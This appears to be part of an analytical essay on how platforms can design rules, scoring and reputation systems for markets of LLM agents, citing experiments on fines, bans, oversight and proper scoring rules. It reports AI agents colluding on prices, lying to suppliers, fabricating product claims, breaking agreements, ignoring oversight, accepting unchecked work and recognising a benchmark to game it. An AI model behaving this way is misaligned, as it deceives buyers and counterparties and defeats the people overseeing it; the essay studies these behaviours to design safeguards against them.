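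In single-round markets, liability worked with every objective. All consumers entered, and although some experts still overcharged, this affected only who got the money. Without a rule, experts that had no objective or maximised their own payoff always intended to undertreat and overcharge, and no consumers came to them. The design partly guaranteed liability's success, though, because the software removed the option of undertreating and left open only whether consumers would enter.

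In theory, verifiability should work just as well, but the LLM consumers mostly looked for low prices rather than for experts with equal margins on both treatments. An expert that charges 3 for the small treatment and 7 for the big one earns 1 either way and has no reason to cheat, so consumers who understood this would go only to experts with equal margins. In markets that lasted 16 rounds, competition among the self-interested experts and those without an objective pushed the price of the big treatment to about 5, below its cost. These experts would have lost money on every big problem they treated properly.

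The 16-round markets left out liability, which had already worked, and added a limited form of reputation in which consumers could recognise an expert they had dealt with before but couldn't see other consumers' experiences. The table gives the percentage of big problems that the experts undertreated, with the market's efficiency in brackets. Efficiency is 0% if all consumers stay away and 100% if experts treat everyone correctly. Each entry is an average over 15 markets.

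| Expert's objective | No rule | Reputation | Verifiability | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8 (47) | 86.7 (78) | 100 (9) | 99.4 (50) |
| Own payoff | 100 (50) | 100 (19) | 97.0 (20) | 100 (35) |
| Fairness | 1.7 (89) | 4.6 (85) | 0.2 (75) | 2.3 (83) |
| Total payoff | 6.4 (87) | 3.4 (85) | 3.3 (95) | 12.5 (84) |

The LLM experts' objective determined whether they undertreated almost always or almost never. Reputation and verifiability changed the rate by at most 13 percentage points. People responded more to these rules in the human experiment that Erlei and Meub use for comparison, where verifiability reduced undertreatment from 73% to 53%, and adding reputation reduced it to 36%.

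The rules' effects look much larger in the efficiency figures, probably in large part because the share of small problems differed between sets of markets. Among experts given no objective, verifiability appears to cut efficiency from 47% to 9%. Nearly every consumer who entered got the small treatment, with or without verifiability, and that treatment works only on small problems. The reported prices and profits imply that it solved about 63% of problems without verifiability and 40% with it, so small problems must have been much more common in the markets without it. If half of the problems had been small in both, efficiency would have been about 25% without verifiability and 31% with it. Among self-interested experts, the same correction turns the apparent harm from reputation (from 50% to 19%) into a slight gain (from 21% to 25%).

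The two generous objectives also had drawbacks. Experts that cared about fairness overtreated 25–39% of small problems, perhaps because spending more on a consumer evens out the payoffs. Without any rule, these experts made no profit, experts that maximised the total payoff lost 0.8 per round, and experts with no objective earned 2.0. A business that runs an expert agent would have little reason to give it either generous objective.

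### Bans that worked and oversight that didn't

Other experiments make it hard to say that fines generally work and bans don't. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026), two competing GPT-5-mini agents settled on prices 57% above the competitive level. When they were also told to avoid collusion, without being told how, prices settled 29% below it. Each figure comes from only five runs, but the runs varied very little, so the effect is almost certainly real.

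GPT-5 Mini is also the model that colluded more under the ban in the Cournot study. One likely reason for the difference is that a seller who sets a price can obey the ban by lowering that price, whereas a firm that chooses two quantities has to work out the competitive output. Some specialisation is normal even without collusion, since the Nash equilibrium quantities are 47 and 27 units. The price ban also pushed margins below the competitive level, to about 4 cents on a cost of $1 instead of 47 cents.

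Instructions are less reliable when an agent has a lot to comply with. *Frontier agents don't comply with standards, even when instructed to* tested agents in adversarial scenarios involving the EU's AI Act and data protection law. The best model reached 70% compliance, and models with downloadable weights reached 39% at most.

Oversight can fail too. In *Oversight is Not Compliance*, Anto and Vazquez tested three kinds on pricing agents: logging their decisions, asking them once to revise a price, and vetoing prices. Vetoes brought Claude Sonnet 4's prices to the competitive level, and requests for revision brought DeepSeek-Chat V3's below it. GPT-5.4 mini kept its prices too high under all three.

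### Rules also reach agents as text

The Cournot study compares sanctions with a written ban, but it can't show how much of the improvement under sanctions came from the fines and how much from the advice that accompanied them. In every round, an updated notice in the prompt gave each sanctioned firm its own status and any penalties. The notice also included advice to diversify across products, which is the behaviour that lowers the collusion tier. Firms under the ban received the same fixed text each time, which also included an instruction to maximise their own profit.

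This objection applies to any fine on an LLM agent, because the agent has to read about the fine before the fine can influence it. Simpler learning algorithms respond to penalties directly. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which the penalty was a term in the formula that updated each pricing algorithm, and collusion fell towards zero as the penalty grew.

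In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) tested a penalty with and without an explanation, using a code-checking task rather than a market. Each agent in a pair was supposed to accept the other's work only after reading the complete record of its checks. The channel between them was too small for that record, but accepting usually earned them points, so they learned to accept anyway. Cahyono then deducted 10 points for each improper acceptance. The table shows how often both agents still broke the rule.

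| Model | No penalty | Penalty without explanation | Penalty with a message naming the violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 83% | 66% | 19% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 100% | 100% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 98% | 86% |

The unexplained penalty had no significant effect on any model. The message made a large difference with GPT-6 Luna but not with the other two. Cahyono didn't test the message without the penalty, so it isn't clear that the message would have worked alone. The penalty was also rather small. It only cancelled the 10 points an agent earned for correctly accepting good work, so pS was barely as large as Δπ.

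Some agents keep breaking rules even when they can read about their punishment. In the simulated society of *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), one agent received 54 of the 57 sanctions and continued to commit crimes. The median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. The paper suggests that deterrence may depend more on the goal in an agent's prompt than on what happens to the agent.

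The wording of a rule matters even when no penalties are involved. In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) tested agents under deferred acceptance, a matching procedure in which an honest ranking is always best. A short explanation of why honesty is safe reduced the average error in the agents' rankings from 4.2% to 0.2%. In an auction, they kept the rule for who wins and what the winner pays, but let agents decide whether to stay in as the price rose instead of asking for a sealed bid. Gemma, an open model from Google, had bid $5.30 too low on average, and the change reduced this error to $0.30. The researchers chose older models because they make mistakes, so stronger models would probably gain less.

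Liability and suspension don't depend on what the agent has read, because the software made it impossible for experts to undertreat or for suspended firms to produce. A fine leaves the choice to the agent, but it can also work through a principal who loses real money and can respond. The simulations include no such principals, so they may understate what fines would achieve on a real platform.

### Other reasons the comparisons aren't clean

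The monitor in the Cournot study checked concentration and specialisation, which the collusion tier also measures. A firm that learns to keep them low will avoid fines and score well, whether or not buyers benefit.

*Institutional AI* reports that the agents in the original experiment often settled at about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. If each firm concentrated on its cheap product, then with the costs and prices above this would count as severe collusion, because the firms specialise far more than in the Nash equilibrium. But the price would be $57.50, lower than the competitive price of $63, and each firm would earn slightly less than under competition, so buyers would have no reason to complain. The pooled results include profits but not prices, and the lower profits under sanctions partly reflect the fines. A better test would score the outcome by what buyers pay.

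Market division also doesn't prove strict collusion, in which each firm avoids competing because the other would punish it. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested for such punishment by copying a running market, forcing one agent in the copy to cut its price, and comparing its rival's behaviour in the two versions. Of nine LLM agents that had prompts but no special training, only one punished the cut. High prices mostly came from rules of thumb that didn't respond to the market. If the firms in the Cournot study were also following a rule of thumb, the advice to diversify might have been enough to make them drop it.

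The two main studies also used different kinds of instruction. The ban in the Cournot study ruled out certain conduct but left the firms with the goal of maximising profit, whereas Erlei and Meub changed the agents' goal. Neither study tested self-interested experts under a ban on fraud, or Cournot firms with the goal of serving buyers. The goal can matter a great deal in a pricing market too. In the experiment by Keppo and colleagues, agents that had to maximise only their immediate profit priced 29% below the competitive level without any ban, about as low as the patient agents did under a ban.

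The Cournot study compared a strict rule with a weak instruction, while the comparison in the longer expert-services markets was between two weak rules and a strong instruction. Neither result supports a general claim that rules matter more than instructions, or the reverse.

### A test that separates the two

To vary the rule and the instruction independently, a designer needs four versions of the market: with neither, with only the rule, with only the instruction, and with both. The Cournot study lacks the version with both a ban and sanctions.

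*When Identity Overrides Incentives* (Manoranjan and Gaikwad, 2026) used this two-by-two design to compare the effects of roles and payoffs. Four agents, including an industrialist and an environmental activist, played games about environmental policy. The prompts varied in whether they described each role's motives and whether they listed the payoffs. In games where everyone did best by choosing the polluting option, two Qwen models settled on that outcome 65–90% of the time when the prompts listed the payoffs but not the motives. When the prompts included both, the Qwen models almost never did. The other two models, from the Llama and Mistral families, didn't settle on it in any version. All four models were small open models. Still, if every prompt had described the roles' motives, the results would have wrongly suggested that payoffs never matter.

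The wording has to stay the same in all four versions, apart from what the designer is testing. Suppose a job board wants sellers to write code carefully. It could tell all sellers that it inspects each job and deducts a stated percentage of their profit for careless work, with the percentage set to zero in the markets without the rule. After every job, it would send all sellers a report in the same format, showing the inspection result and the amount deducted. Sellers without the penalty would then also learn when the job board judged their work careless, so any remaining difference would come from the deduction, not the message.

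The instruction can be a single sentence about the seller's objective, which is to maximise either its own profit or the combined gain of seller and buyer. To measure success, the designer should use something the inspection doesn't cover, such as hidden tests of the code. The results might look like this:

| Careful jobs out of 100 | No penalty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Objective: own profit | 20 | 60 |
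| Objective: combined gain | 50 | 65 |

In this made-up example, the penalty adds 40 careful jobs when sellers pursue their own profit, but only 15 when they pursue the combined gain. Switching sellers to the combined-gain objective adds 30 without the penalty and 5 with it. Comparing only the totals for the penalty alone (60) and the objective alone (50) would show that the penalty works somewhat better, but not that each makes the other much less useful. If both together had produced 95 careful jobs instead of 65, it would make sense to use both.

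### Which to prefer

If the platform can observe the conduct it wants to prevent, a rule is usually better than an instruction. The most reliable rules remove either the option to misbehave, as liability did, or the reason to. Cahyono removed the reason by enlarging the channel so that agents could send each other complete records. Agents that had become used to breaking the rule then accepted faulty code in only 2 of 135 cases.

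Fines are riskier, because a small one can be worse than none. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) tested twelve language models as procurement chatbots that had to follow environmental regulations. Stating a penalty could turn a legal duty into a cost-benefit calculation that favoured breaking the law. The paper cites a famous study of daycare centres that found a similar effect. When the centres introduced a fine for picking up children late, more parents came late, because they saw the fine as a price. If the expected fine (pS) is less than the gain from cheating (Δπ), a platform should raise the fine or improve its monitoring before announcing the fine, because otherwise its agents can calculate that cheating is profitable.

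If the platform can't observe the conduct, fines have to be impractically large. If the monitor in the Cournot market caught firms dividing the market only 2% of the time, the fine would have to be $17,800, or about ten rounds of a colluding firm's profit, and a firm that couldn't pay might leave. The designer should first check whether the result of the conduct is observable. Liability, for example, only requires knowing whether the problem went away, not what the expert found in its diagnosis.

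When the result is hidden as well, an instruction is the best option left, provided that the designer writes the agents' prompts, as a company does when it runs a market among its own agents. Findings from the expert-services market suggest changing the agents' objective rather than adding a ban to a prompt that otherwise sets profit as the goal. The company should still have people closely check a sample of the work, since even strong models don't always follow their prompts.

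On an open platform, the principals write the prompts. As Keppo and colleagues point out, firms may have no incentive to tell their agents not to collude, and outsiders may be unable to verify that they have done so. The platform therefore has to rely mainly on rules, and the ones most likely to work are those that impose a loss on the principal. *Guardrails Between Agents* similarly notes that punishing its repeat offender achieved nothing, but that the organisation running the agent is still subject to contracts, courts and liability. The platform also writes the descriptions of its rules, so it can at least make those descriptions clear.

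The hardest case is an open platform that can't observe the conduct. It can try to make honesty profitable, so that principals choose honest objectives for their agents. Verifiability made honesty profitable in the expert-services market, even though it hardly reduced fraud by self-interested experts. Experts that cared about fairness earned 0.85 per round under the rule, compared with 0.54 for experts that maximised their own payoff. But all four experts in a market always had the same objective, so we don't know whether a fair-minded expert would still earn more than three selfish competitors.

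## Choosing how agents are scored

On an open platform, principals write their agents' prompts, but most will presumably write whatever gets a good score. The scoring rule therefore gives the platform some influence over what agents try to achieve. The platform can score agents by their absolute profit, their rank among rivals, the sales or approval they win, or the accuracy of their claims.

### Profit or rank

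Suppose an agent has earned $100, its only rival has earned $98, and there is time for one more trade. Selling the rival a program would earn the agent $3 and the rival $6.

| | Agent | Rival | Agent's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sale | $100 | $98 | First |
| Sale | $103 | $104 | Second |

The sale would earn the leading agent $3 and its rival $6. An agent maximizing profit should therefore sell, but one trying to finish first should refuse, because it leads by only $2 and the sale would put it $1 behind. Refusing wastes $9 of surplus. In general, a leader stays ahead after a trade only if its lead plus its own gain exceeds the rival's gain. By the same logic, an agent that is $2 behind and trying to finish first should be willing to spend $5 to make its rival lose $8, since it would end up $1 ahead.

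More competitors weaken this effect. If a third agent has $102, the seller is second with or without the sale, so it has no reason to refuse the $3. Rank scoring should therefore deter the most trade in small markets and near the end of the scoring period, when agents can see which trades would lower their rank.

To measure the damage, a designer can offer agents the same trades under both scoring rules and count the profitable trades they turn down under each. Some models may act on rank even when nobody rewards it. *neuralFOMO* (2025) tested eight models by telling each one whether it was ahead of or behind a peer, then having it choose one of four ways to allocate points between the two. Envious behaviour appeared in only some cases.

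There are still good reasons to use ranks. Edward Lazear and Sherwin Rosen set them out in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (1981), the founding paper of the economic theory of tournaments. In their model, two workers choose how hard to work, luck also affects their output, and whoever produces more gets the larger of two fixed prizes. Each worker increases their effort until

(W₁ − W₂) × g = C′

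where W₁ and W₂ are the prizes, g is the amount by which an extra unit of output raises the chance of winning, and C′ is the cost of producing that unit. If an extra unit raises the chance by two percentage points, a prize gap of $500 motivates workers as much as paying them $10 per unit. The employer only has to know who produced more, not how much, and any luck that affects both workers equally, such as a slow week, cancels out.

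The prize gap also gives each worker a reason to harm the other. Lazear added sabotage to the theory in a 1989 paper and concluded that employers should make prizes more equal where workers can undermine each other, although a smaller gap weakens the incentive to work.

Ranking agents also encourages them to gamble. Suppose an agent is $10 behind the leader with one job left. A safe job earns $5, while a risky one has a 30% chance of earning $20 and a 70% chance of losing $20. The risky job loses $8 on average, but only it can put the agent in first place, and the principal bears the loss. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a race game with a similar conflict, in which unsafe choices bring faster progress but raise the winner's risk of a setback. In its benchmark theoretical model, the most common strategy is to play unsafe throughout when the maximum risk of a setback is 10%, and to start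 unsafe and then copy the opponent when it is 60%. The most common strategy starts with a safe move only when the maximum risk is 90%. A platform that penalises reckless winners may therefore have to catch most of them to make agents cautious from the start.

Trailing agents are probably gambling if their results become more spread out towards the end of a scoring period. The platform can then average scores over many periods or stop publishing the standings. To prevent sabotage, it can compare each agent with agents in a separate copy of the market, whose results the agent can't affect. Subtracting that group's average profit from the agent's own still removes the effect of a slow week if both markets are slow. These changes might also reduce the laddering that *House Rules* found under placement-based scoring, but nobody seems to have tested this.

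### What profit leaves out

An agent scored by absolute profit has no reason to harm a rival for the sake of it, but it also has no reason to care whether its profit harms other people. The AI testing company Andon Labs has scored many models this way. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year, finding suppliers, negotiating by email and dealing with complaints. The prompt tells the agent to maximise its profits and bank balance, and says that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance" at the end of the year.

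In the Arena version, several agents run machines at the same location. They can email and trade with each other, but each still gets its own score. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives these average final balances from September:

| Model | Alone (six runs) | Arena (four games) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |
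| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |

All three models lied to suppliers. Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model was processing, or if the model's reasoning showed that it had made the number up on purpose. Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices its previous distributor had charged by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that it had paid these lower amounts. It did this in a solo run, so competition for rank can't explain the lie. But a model can score high without lying. GPT-6 Astra earned the most of any model, $15,515, and Andon Labs never saw it lie.

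Behaviour towards rivals varied just as much. Claude Opus 5 had proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games, whereas Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and always rejected it. Earlier in the year, Claude Opus 4.8 had formed fewer cartels than its predecessors but also earned less, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026). But the next model, Claude Fable 5, formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. Profit scoring therefore allows collusion but doesn't make every model collude.

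One cartel in a July game collapsed almost at once. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to charge at least $2.15 for drinks that cost them $1.50, then charged $2.14 itself. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. The agents could complain to a "management" address, but received only noncommittal replies. TechFeed, a Japanese news aggregator, reports that Opus 5 went on to break 11 agreements, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi K3. Sol still finished first with about $7,400, just ahead of Opus 5 with about $7,000.

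It isn't clear whether the Arena tests profit scoring. *Andon Labs*, a set of notes on Anthropic's report about its Claude Mythos Preview model, quotes an Arena prompt that threatened underperforming agents with shutdown. If later games used the same prompt, agents had to outrank their rivals to avoid shutdown. Undercutting a rival by one cent can improve an agent's score whether it is scored on profit or rank, so the July game doesn't help distinguish the two. A proper test would run the same models with and without the threat.

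Another problem is that models may recognise the benchmark. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 knew in November that it was taking a test and remembered details from the paper about the test. It suspected that supplier failures and customer complaints were traps, placed only small orders and came 12th. Models might behave better or worse in a market of real traders than in these simulations.

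A platform can find out whether agents profit at others' expense by comparing the agents' claims with their own records, as Andon Labs did. It can also compare their prices with the competitive level and check how many justified refunds they refuse. It should then deduct the losses an agent causes from that agent's score. If it detects only some of these losses, it has to deduct more than the agent gained, for the same reason that fines for collusion have to exceed the gain from it.

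Profit scoring can also reward doing nothing. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI models run real businesses and compete for profit. At an early stage, all 15 businesses had lost money, so an agent that never opened one would have ranked first. The five run by OpenAI's models had made no sales and lost $89 on average, while the other ten had made 12 sales and lost $230 on average. Publishing sales alongside profit makes inactivity visible, and a longer scoring period gives early spending time to pay off.

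### Sales and approval

Sales are easier to observe than profit, but a buyer often decides before finding out whether the seller's claims are true. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience with sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 different people who chose between them, and El and Zou trained the model that wrote the messages on the one most of these people preferred. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful.

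The table shows the results for the second version. A win rate of 50% means the audience liked the trained and untrained models equally. GPT-4o checked the messages against the original product description, biography or article.

| Task and type of falsehood | Model | Win rate against untrained model | Falsehoods before training | Falsehoods after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, misrepresentation | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
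| Sales, misrepresentation | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, disinformation | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, disinformation | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, disinformation | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, disinformation | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Qwen's false posts on social media nearly tripled, but the sales results are much weaker than they sound in the abstract. The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, although these figures come from two differently trained versions of Llama. The version with the 6.3% gain had only a 5.7% rise in deception. Even the 14.0% rise means that about 27 of 1,024 test pitches were misleading instead of about 23, a difference that could easily be chance.

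The Llama result for social media also shows that a model can become more popular and more accurate at once. In the simpler version of the training, Qwen's misrepresentation rose from 0.91% to 1.43% although its sales hardly changed, so some of the harm may come from the training itself rather than from the pressure to sell. Training a model on randomly chosen pitches would help separate these two causes.

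The effect on sales seems to carry over to people. Human participants preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). But neither they nor the simulated customers used the product, so the seller faced no penalty for inventing an advantage. One pitch described a watch case's "soft and flexible silicone material", which the original description didn't mention. A platform can reveal such inventions by checking pitches against the goods. It can also change the score by counting a sale only once the buyer has used the product and kept it.

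Changing the score won't help if agents misbehave against their own interests. In *MemeEconomy* (2026), ten agents competed for karma, the approval points of a social network. The two agents that most often chose the most harmful category of post finished last. *MemeEconomy* also recalculated each agent's score without its harmful choices, and nine of the ten would have earned more karma. Agents chose harmful content 63.3% of the time after the platform removed a post, compared with 34.5% after a round without a removal. The removals may not have caused this difference, because agents that often choose harmful posts also have more posts removed. The recalculation is more useful to a designer. If an agent would have scored higher without its misconduct, the designer should look for the cause in the model or its prompt first.

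With approval scoring, agents' behaviour also depends on who the judge is. *The Hunger Game Debate* (2025) studied models that competed in debates. The models became less aggressive and self-promoting when they had a fair judge or judged one another, and they flattered much more when the judge was biased. A platform can test for this by swapping judges and checking whether the agents' answers change. It can also hide sellers' names from the judge to remove one source of bias.

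### Paying for accurate claims

A platform can pay sellers according to how close their claims come to the truth, instead of rewarding the seller who makes the best claim. A scoring rule is proper if an honest report maximises the expected payment, and strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected payment. A rule can look reasonable without being proper.

Suppose a seller believes its code has a 70% chance of passing the buyer's tests, and the platform asks it to state this chance. A simple rule might pay $10 times the stated chance of passing if the code passes, and $10 times the stated chance of failure if it fails. The quadratic rule pays $10 minus $10 times the squared error, where the error is the difference between the stated chance of passing and the result (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail). A seller that states 70% gets $9.10 if the code passes and $5.10 if it fails, or $7.90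 on average.

| Stated chance | Expected payment, simple rule | Expected payment, quadratic rule |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $5.00 | $7.50 |
| 70% (honest) | $5.80 | $7.90 |
| 90% | $6.60 | $7.50 |
| 100% | $7.00 | $7.00 |

The seller does best under the simple rule by claiming certainty. Under the quadratic rule, any misreport costs it $10 times the squared distance between its report and its true belief.

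This holds for a single sale, but a bolder claim may also attract more buyers. Suppose the price of the code only covers the seller's costs, so the seller's profit is the scoring payment. With ten buyers, an honest seller earns $79.00. A seller that exaggerates by stating 90% and gains an eleventh buyer earns 11 × $7.50 = $82.50. The platform could fix this by charging sellers $5 per sale. The honest seller would then earn $29.00 and the exaggerating seller $27.50, and an honest seller would still make at least $2.50 per sale on average, whatever the quality of its code.

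Shen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM eBay*, built a market around a rule of this kind. The sellers offer language models that they have trained further on their own texts. A buyer who wants a model for a particular writing style saves computing costs by starting from one whose style is already close, but can't check the style before buying. Each seller states its model's style as a list of numbers. The platform has the model respond to hidden prompts, measures the style of the responses, and shows buyers the average of the claim and the measurement. For every sale, the seller receives

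price × (1 + 0.6 × score)

The score is on average 1 minus the squared distance between the claimed and the true style. It can't fall below −0.2, which limits how much honest sellers can lose from unlucky measurements. Shen and colleagues prove that honesty is a best response exactly when the extra profit from attracting buyers with a false claim is no larger than the resulting loss in scoring payments. Honest sellers receive about 1.6 times the price on average, while buyers pay only the price, so the platform would have to cover the difference.

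They compared the mechanism with other designs in a simulated market with 50 sellers, 40% of them inclined to misreport, and 500 buyers. Efficiency is the total gain as a percentage of what buyers with perfect information would achieve.

| Market | Error in style claims | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Claims only, no checks | 0.424 | 85.5% |
| Auction | 0.364 | 92.2% |
| Fixed price with checks | 0.147 | 93.6% |
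| LLM eBay | 0.015 | 96.3% |

The auction left most false claims in place because it rewarded high bids rather than accuracy. The fixed price with checks did better, but sellers still lost no money by lying. LLM eBay nearly eliminated the error, but the simulated sellers weren't LLM agents, so the result depends on the simulation's assumptions about how sellers respond to payments.

Most of the practical benefit seems to come from the checks. When Shen and colleagues removed only the scoring payment from their mechanism, efficiency was still 95.9%. They also trained real models to see how many steps buyers would need after choosing under each system. Across 30 comparisons, the average was 400 steps with claims only, 380 with a fixed price and checks, and 366 with LLM eBay. LLM eBay therefore needed 8.5% fewer steps than claims only (95% confidence interval 1.0% to 15.9%), but only about 4%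 fewer than the fixed-price market.

Scoring rewards accurate claims, so a seller can earn a high score for bad work by admitting that it will probably fail. In the example with the $10 payments, a seller that admits its code has only a 10% chance of passing earns $9.10 per sale, more than the honest seller of much better code. Comparing scoring payments with the results of the work would reveal this problem. The remedy is to pay for accuracy only when a buyer has seen the claim and still chosen to buy, as LLM eBay does.

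Sellers can also manipulate the check. When simulated sellers adjusted their models' responses to the hidden prompts, efficiency fell to 80.6% under a strong attack and 68.9% when they fully controlled the measurement. A model that can recognise a benchmark, as Fable 5.2 did, might also recognise a platform's test prompts. For goods such as code, the platform can score the claim against the work the buyer receives instead of using separate test prompts.

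## Choosing how reviews and complaints affect a seller

A platform can pay sellers for accurate claims only if it can check the claims. Often it can't tell whether a coat is waterproof or whether a program will fail in a month, so it relies on what buyers report.

Reviews and complaints help buyers avoid a bad seller before a trade, even if that seller never changes. They can also deter sellers from doing bad work, because a seller with bad reviews may lose later sales. In the example of the invoice program, sloppy work earned the seller $30 more than careful work when the shop paid in advance, and each careful job earned it $20. To offset the extra $30, a bad review therefore has to lose the seller at least two later jobs. If only one cheated buyer in four writes a review, each review has to lose the seller six.

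### What the platform has to decide

The platform must first decide who may review. It can accept reviews from anyone, which makes fake reviews easy to post, or only from buyers who have paid.

A market's operator also has to decide who sees the reviews. If buyers know only their own past trades, a seller can cheat each of them once. Such private records had mixed effects in Erlei and Meub's expert-services market. In *House Rules*, purchases fell to about a fifth without public reviews.

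Publishing reviews immediately gives other buyers the earliest warning. But if buyers and sellers review each other, whoever writes second can retaliate, so the platform may want to hold both reviews until both sides have written or a deadline has passed. A long delay, however, helps sellers who cheat. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market in which ratings appeared late. When asked about their plans, about 43% of the GPT-4o sellers said they intended to exploit the first rounds, before any ratings were visible, and 16% said they intended to exploit the delay in later rounds. Plans to cheat before leaving the market or to come back under a new name were even more common.

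Old reviews are useful until a seller's behaviour changes. Suppose a seller has 200 good reviews and then cheats ten buyers, who all complain. Its all-time rating is still 95%, but its rating over the last ten trades is zero. The shorter record reveals the change, but the seller can clear the complaints from it with ten honest, low-priced sales.

In *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off with real payments made through x402, a standard that lets software pay for online services. They rated sellers from payment records and checked whether buyers went on to choose the top-rated new seller. With 15 days of records, 12.9% of buyers did, compared with 24.7% with 30 days and 22.8% with 90. The longer record covered more sellers, but that also meant more candidates for the top place.

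A platform should show the number of reviews along with the score. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) treats the two as separate parts of a reputation, because the same score is worth more with a long record behind it. The paper also shows that fear of losing a reputation deters cheating only if it is hard enough to build a new one.

The last decision is how to treat false complaints, which satisfied buyers sometimes make by mistake. Ignoring complaints lets sellers lie without penalty, but acting on every complaint punishes honest sellers.

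### A penalty that forgives some complaints

In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed a penalty for a platform that sees only complaints. They built simulated markets from real product catalogues. In each round, LLM sellers revise their listings and can add product claims. The researchers know each product's true attributes and count every unsupported addition as a fabrication, but the platform never sees the attributes or the counts.

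A seller's reputation r lies between 0 and 1, and the seller sees it as a rating of up to five stars. After each round, the platform updates it:

new r = r + ρ(1 − r) − P

Here ρ is the share of the missing reputation that comes back each round, and P is the penalty. The result can't go below 0 or above 1.

The obvious penalty, P = cD, is proportional to the complaint rate D, with c setting its strength. It permanently lowers an honest seller's rating if some satisfied buyers complain by mistake, because the rating settles where the recovery equals the penalty. If 5% of satisfied buyers do so, c is 1 and the recovery rate ρ is 0.25, the rating settles at 1 − 0.05/0.25 = 0.8, or four stars out of five.

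Yang and colleagues instead use a penalty they call CARP (Complaint-driven Adaptive Reputation Penalty):

P = c(1 + λr) · max(0, D − τ)

The platform penalises a seller for complaints only when the complaint rate exceeds a threshold, τ. It sets τ somewhat above the rate of false complaints. With a false-complaint rate of 5% and a margin of half that rate, τ is 7.5%.

The slope λ increases the penalty for a given complaint rate as a seller's rating rises. Yang and colleagues assume that buyers scrutinise a trusted seller's claims less, so each lie leads to fewer complaints. Their λ of 3.6 means misled buyers complain 4.6 times as often about a seller with no reputation as about one with a perfect reputation. The factor 1 + λr offsets this difference.

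Take a seller with r = 0.9 (4.5 stars) and a complaint rate of 17.5%, and let c = 1. The penalty is

P = (1 + 3.6 × 0.9) × (0.175 − 0.075) = 4.24 × 0.1 = 0.424

Before any recovery, the seller drops to about 2.4 stars. A one-star seller with the same complaint rate would lose only 0.172, and an honest seller with a complaint rate of 5% would lose nothing.

Yang and colleagues assumed the value of λ rather than measuring it, because a platform that sees only complaints doesn't know which buyers were misled. If buyers complain as readily about trusted sellers as about others, the slope only punishes the best-rated sellers most. A platform could find out by inspecting a sample of purchases at each rating level and checking how many of the misled buyers complained.

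The table shows what share of its sales an honest seller kept under CARP and its rivals:

| Policy | How it treats complaints | Honest seller's sales |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Ignores them | 100% |
| CARP | Forgives a band, then penalises by reputation | 100% |
| Beta reputation | Averages the seller's whole history | 96% |
| EWMA | Gives recent complaints more weight | 96% |
| CUSUM | Penalises once accumulated complaints pass a threshold | 96% |
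| Flat penalty (c = 3) | Penalises all of them at the same rate | 91% |
| CARP without the band | Penalises all of them, by reputation | 89% |

CARP also produced the best result for consumers with all four models tested, on a measure that combined the share of misled buyers with honest sellers' losses. But sellers under every policy received a written note after their reputation fell, so this comparison doesn't show what the penalty would achieve without the note.

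Small sellers may not do as well as the 100% suggests. An honest seller with 20 sales in a round and a false-complaint rate of 5% has a 26% chance of getting at least two complaints, which is above the band. Two complaints would lower a 4.5-star rating by about half a star. With 200 sales, the chance of exceeding the band is about 4%. A platform should therefore pool several rounds of a small seller's sales before calculating the penalty.

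### Why an honesty instruction wasn't enough

Telling sellers to be honest does not remove the need for a penalty. Yang and colleagues told four models to include an attribute only if the product had it, but under competitive pressure, 63–80% of the claims the models added were fabricated.

Changing the wording of the honesty instruction helped little. Yang and colleagues tried six versions, including a polite request, a strict ban, an appeal to ethics and a checklist. When the prompt told sellers to beat their competitors, fabrication ranged from 43% to 93%, compared with 82–99% without any honesty instruction. The most effective version warned that false claims lead to complaints, a lower reputation and a penalty. It reduced fabrication to 48% with GPT-4.1 mini and 43% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only to 72% with Llama 3.3 70B and 81% with Gemma 3 27B.

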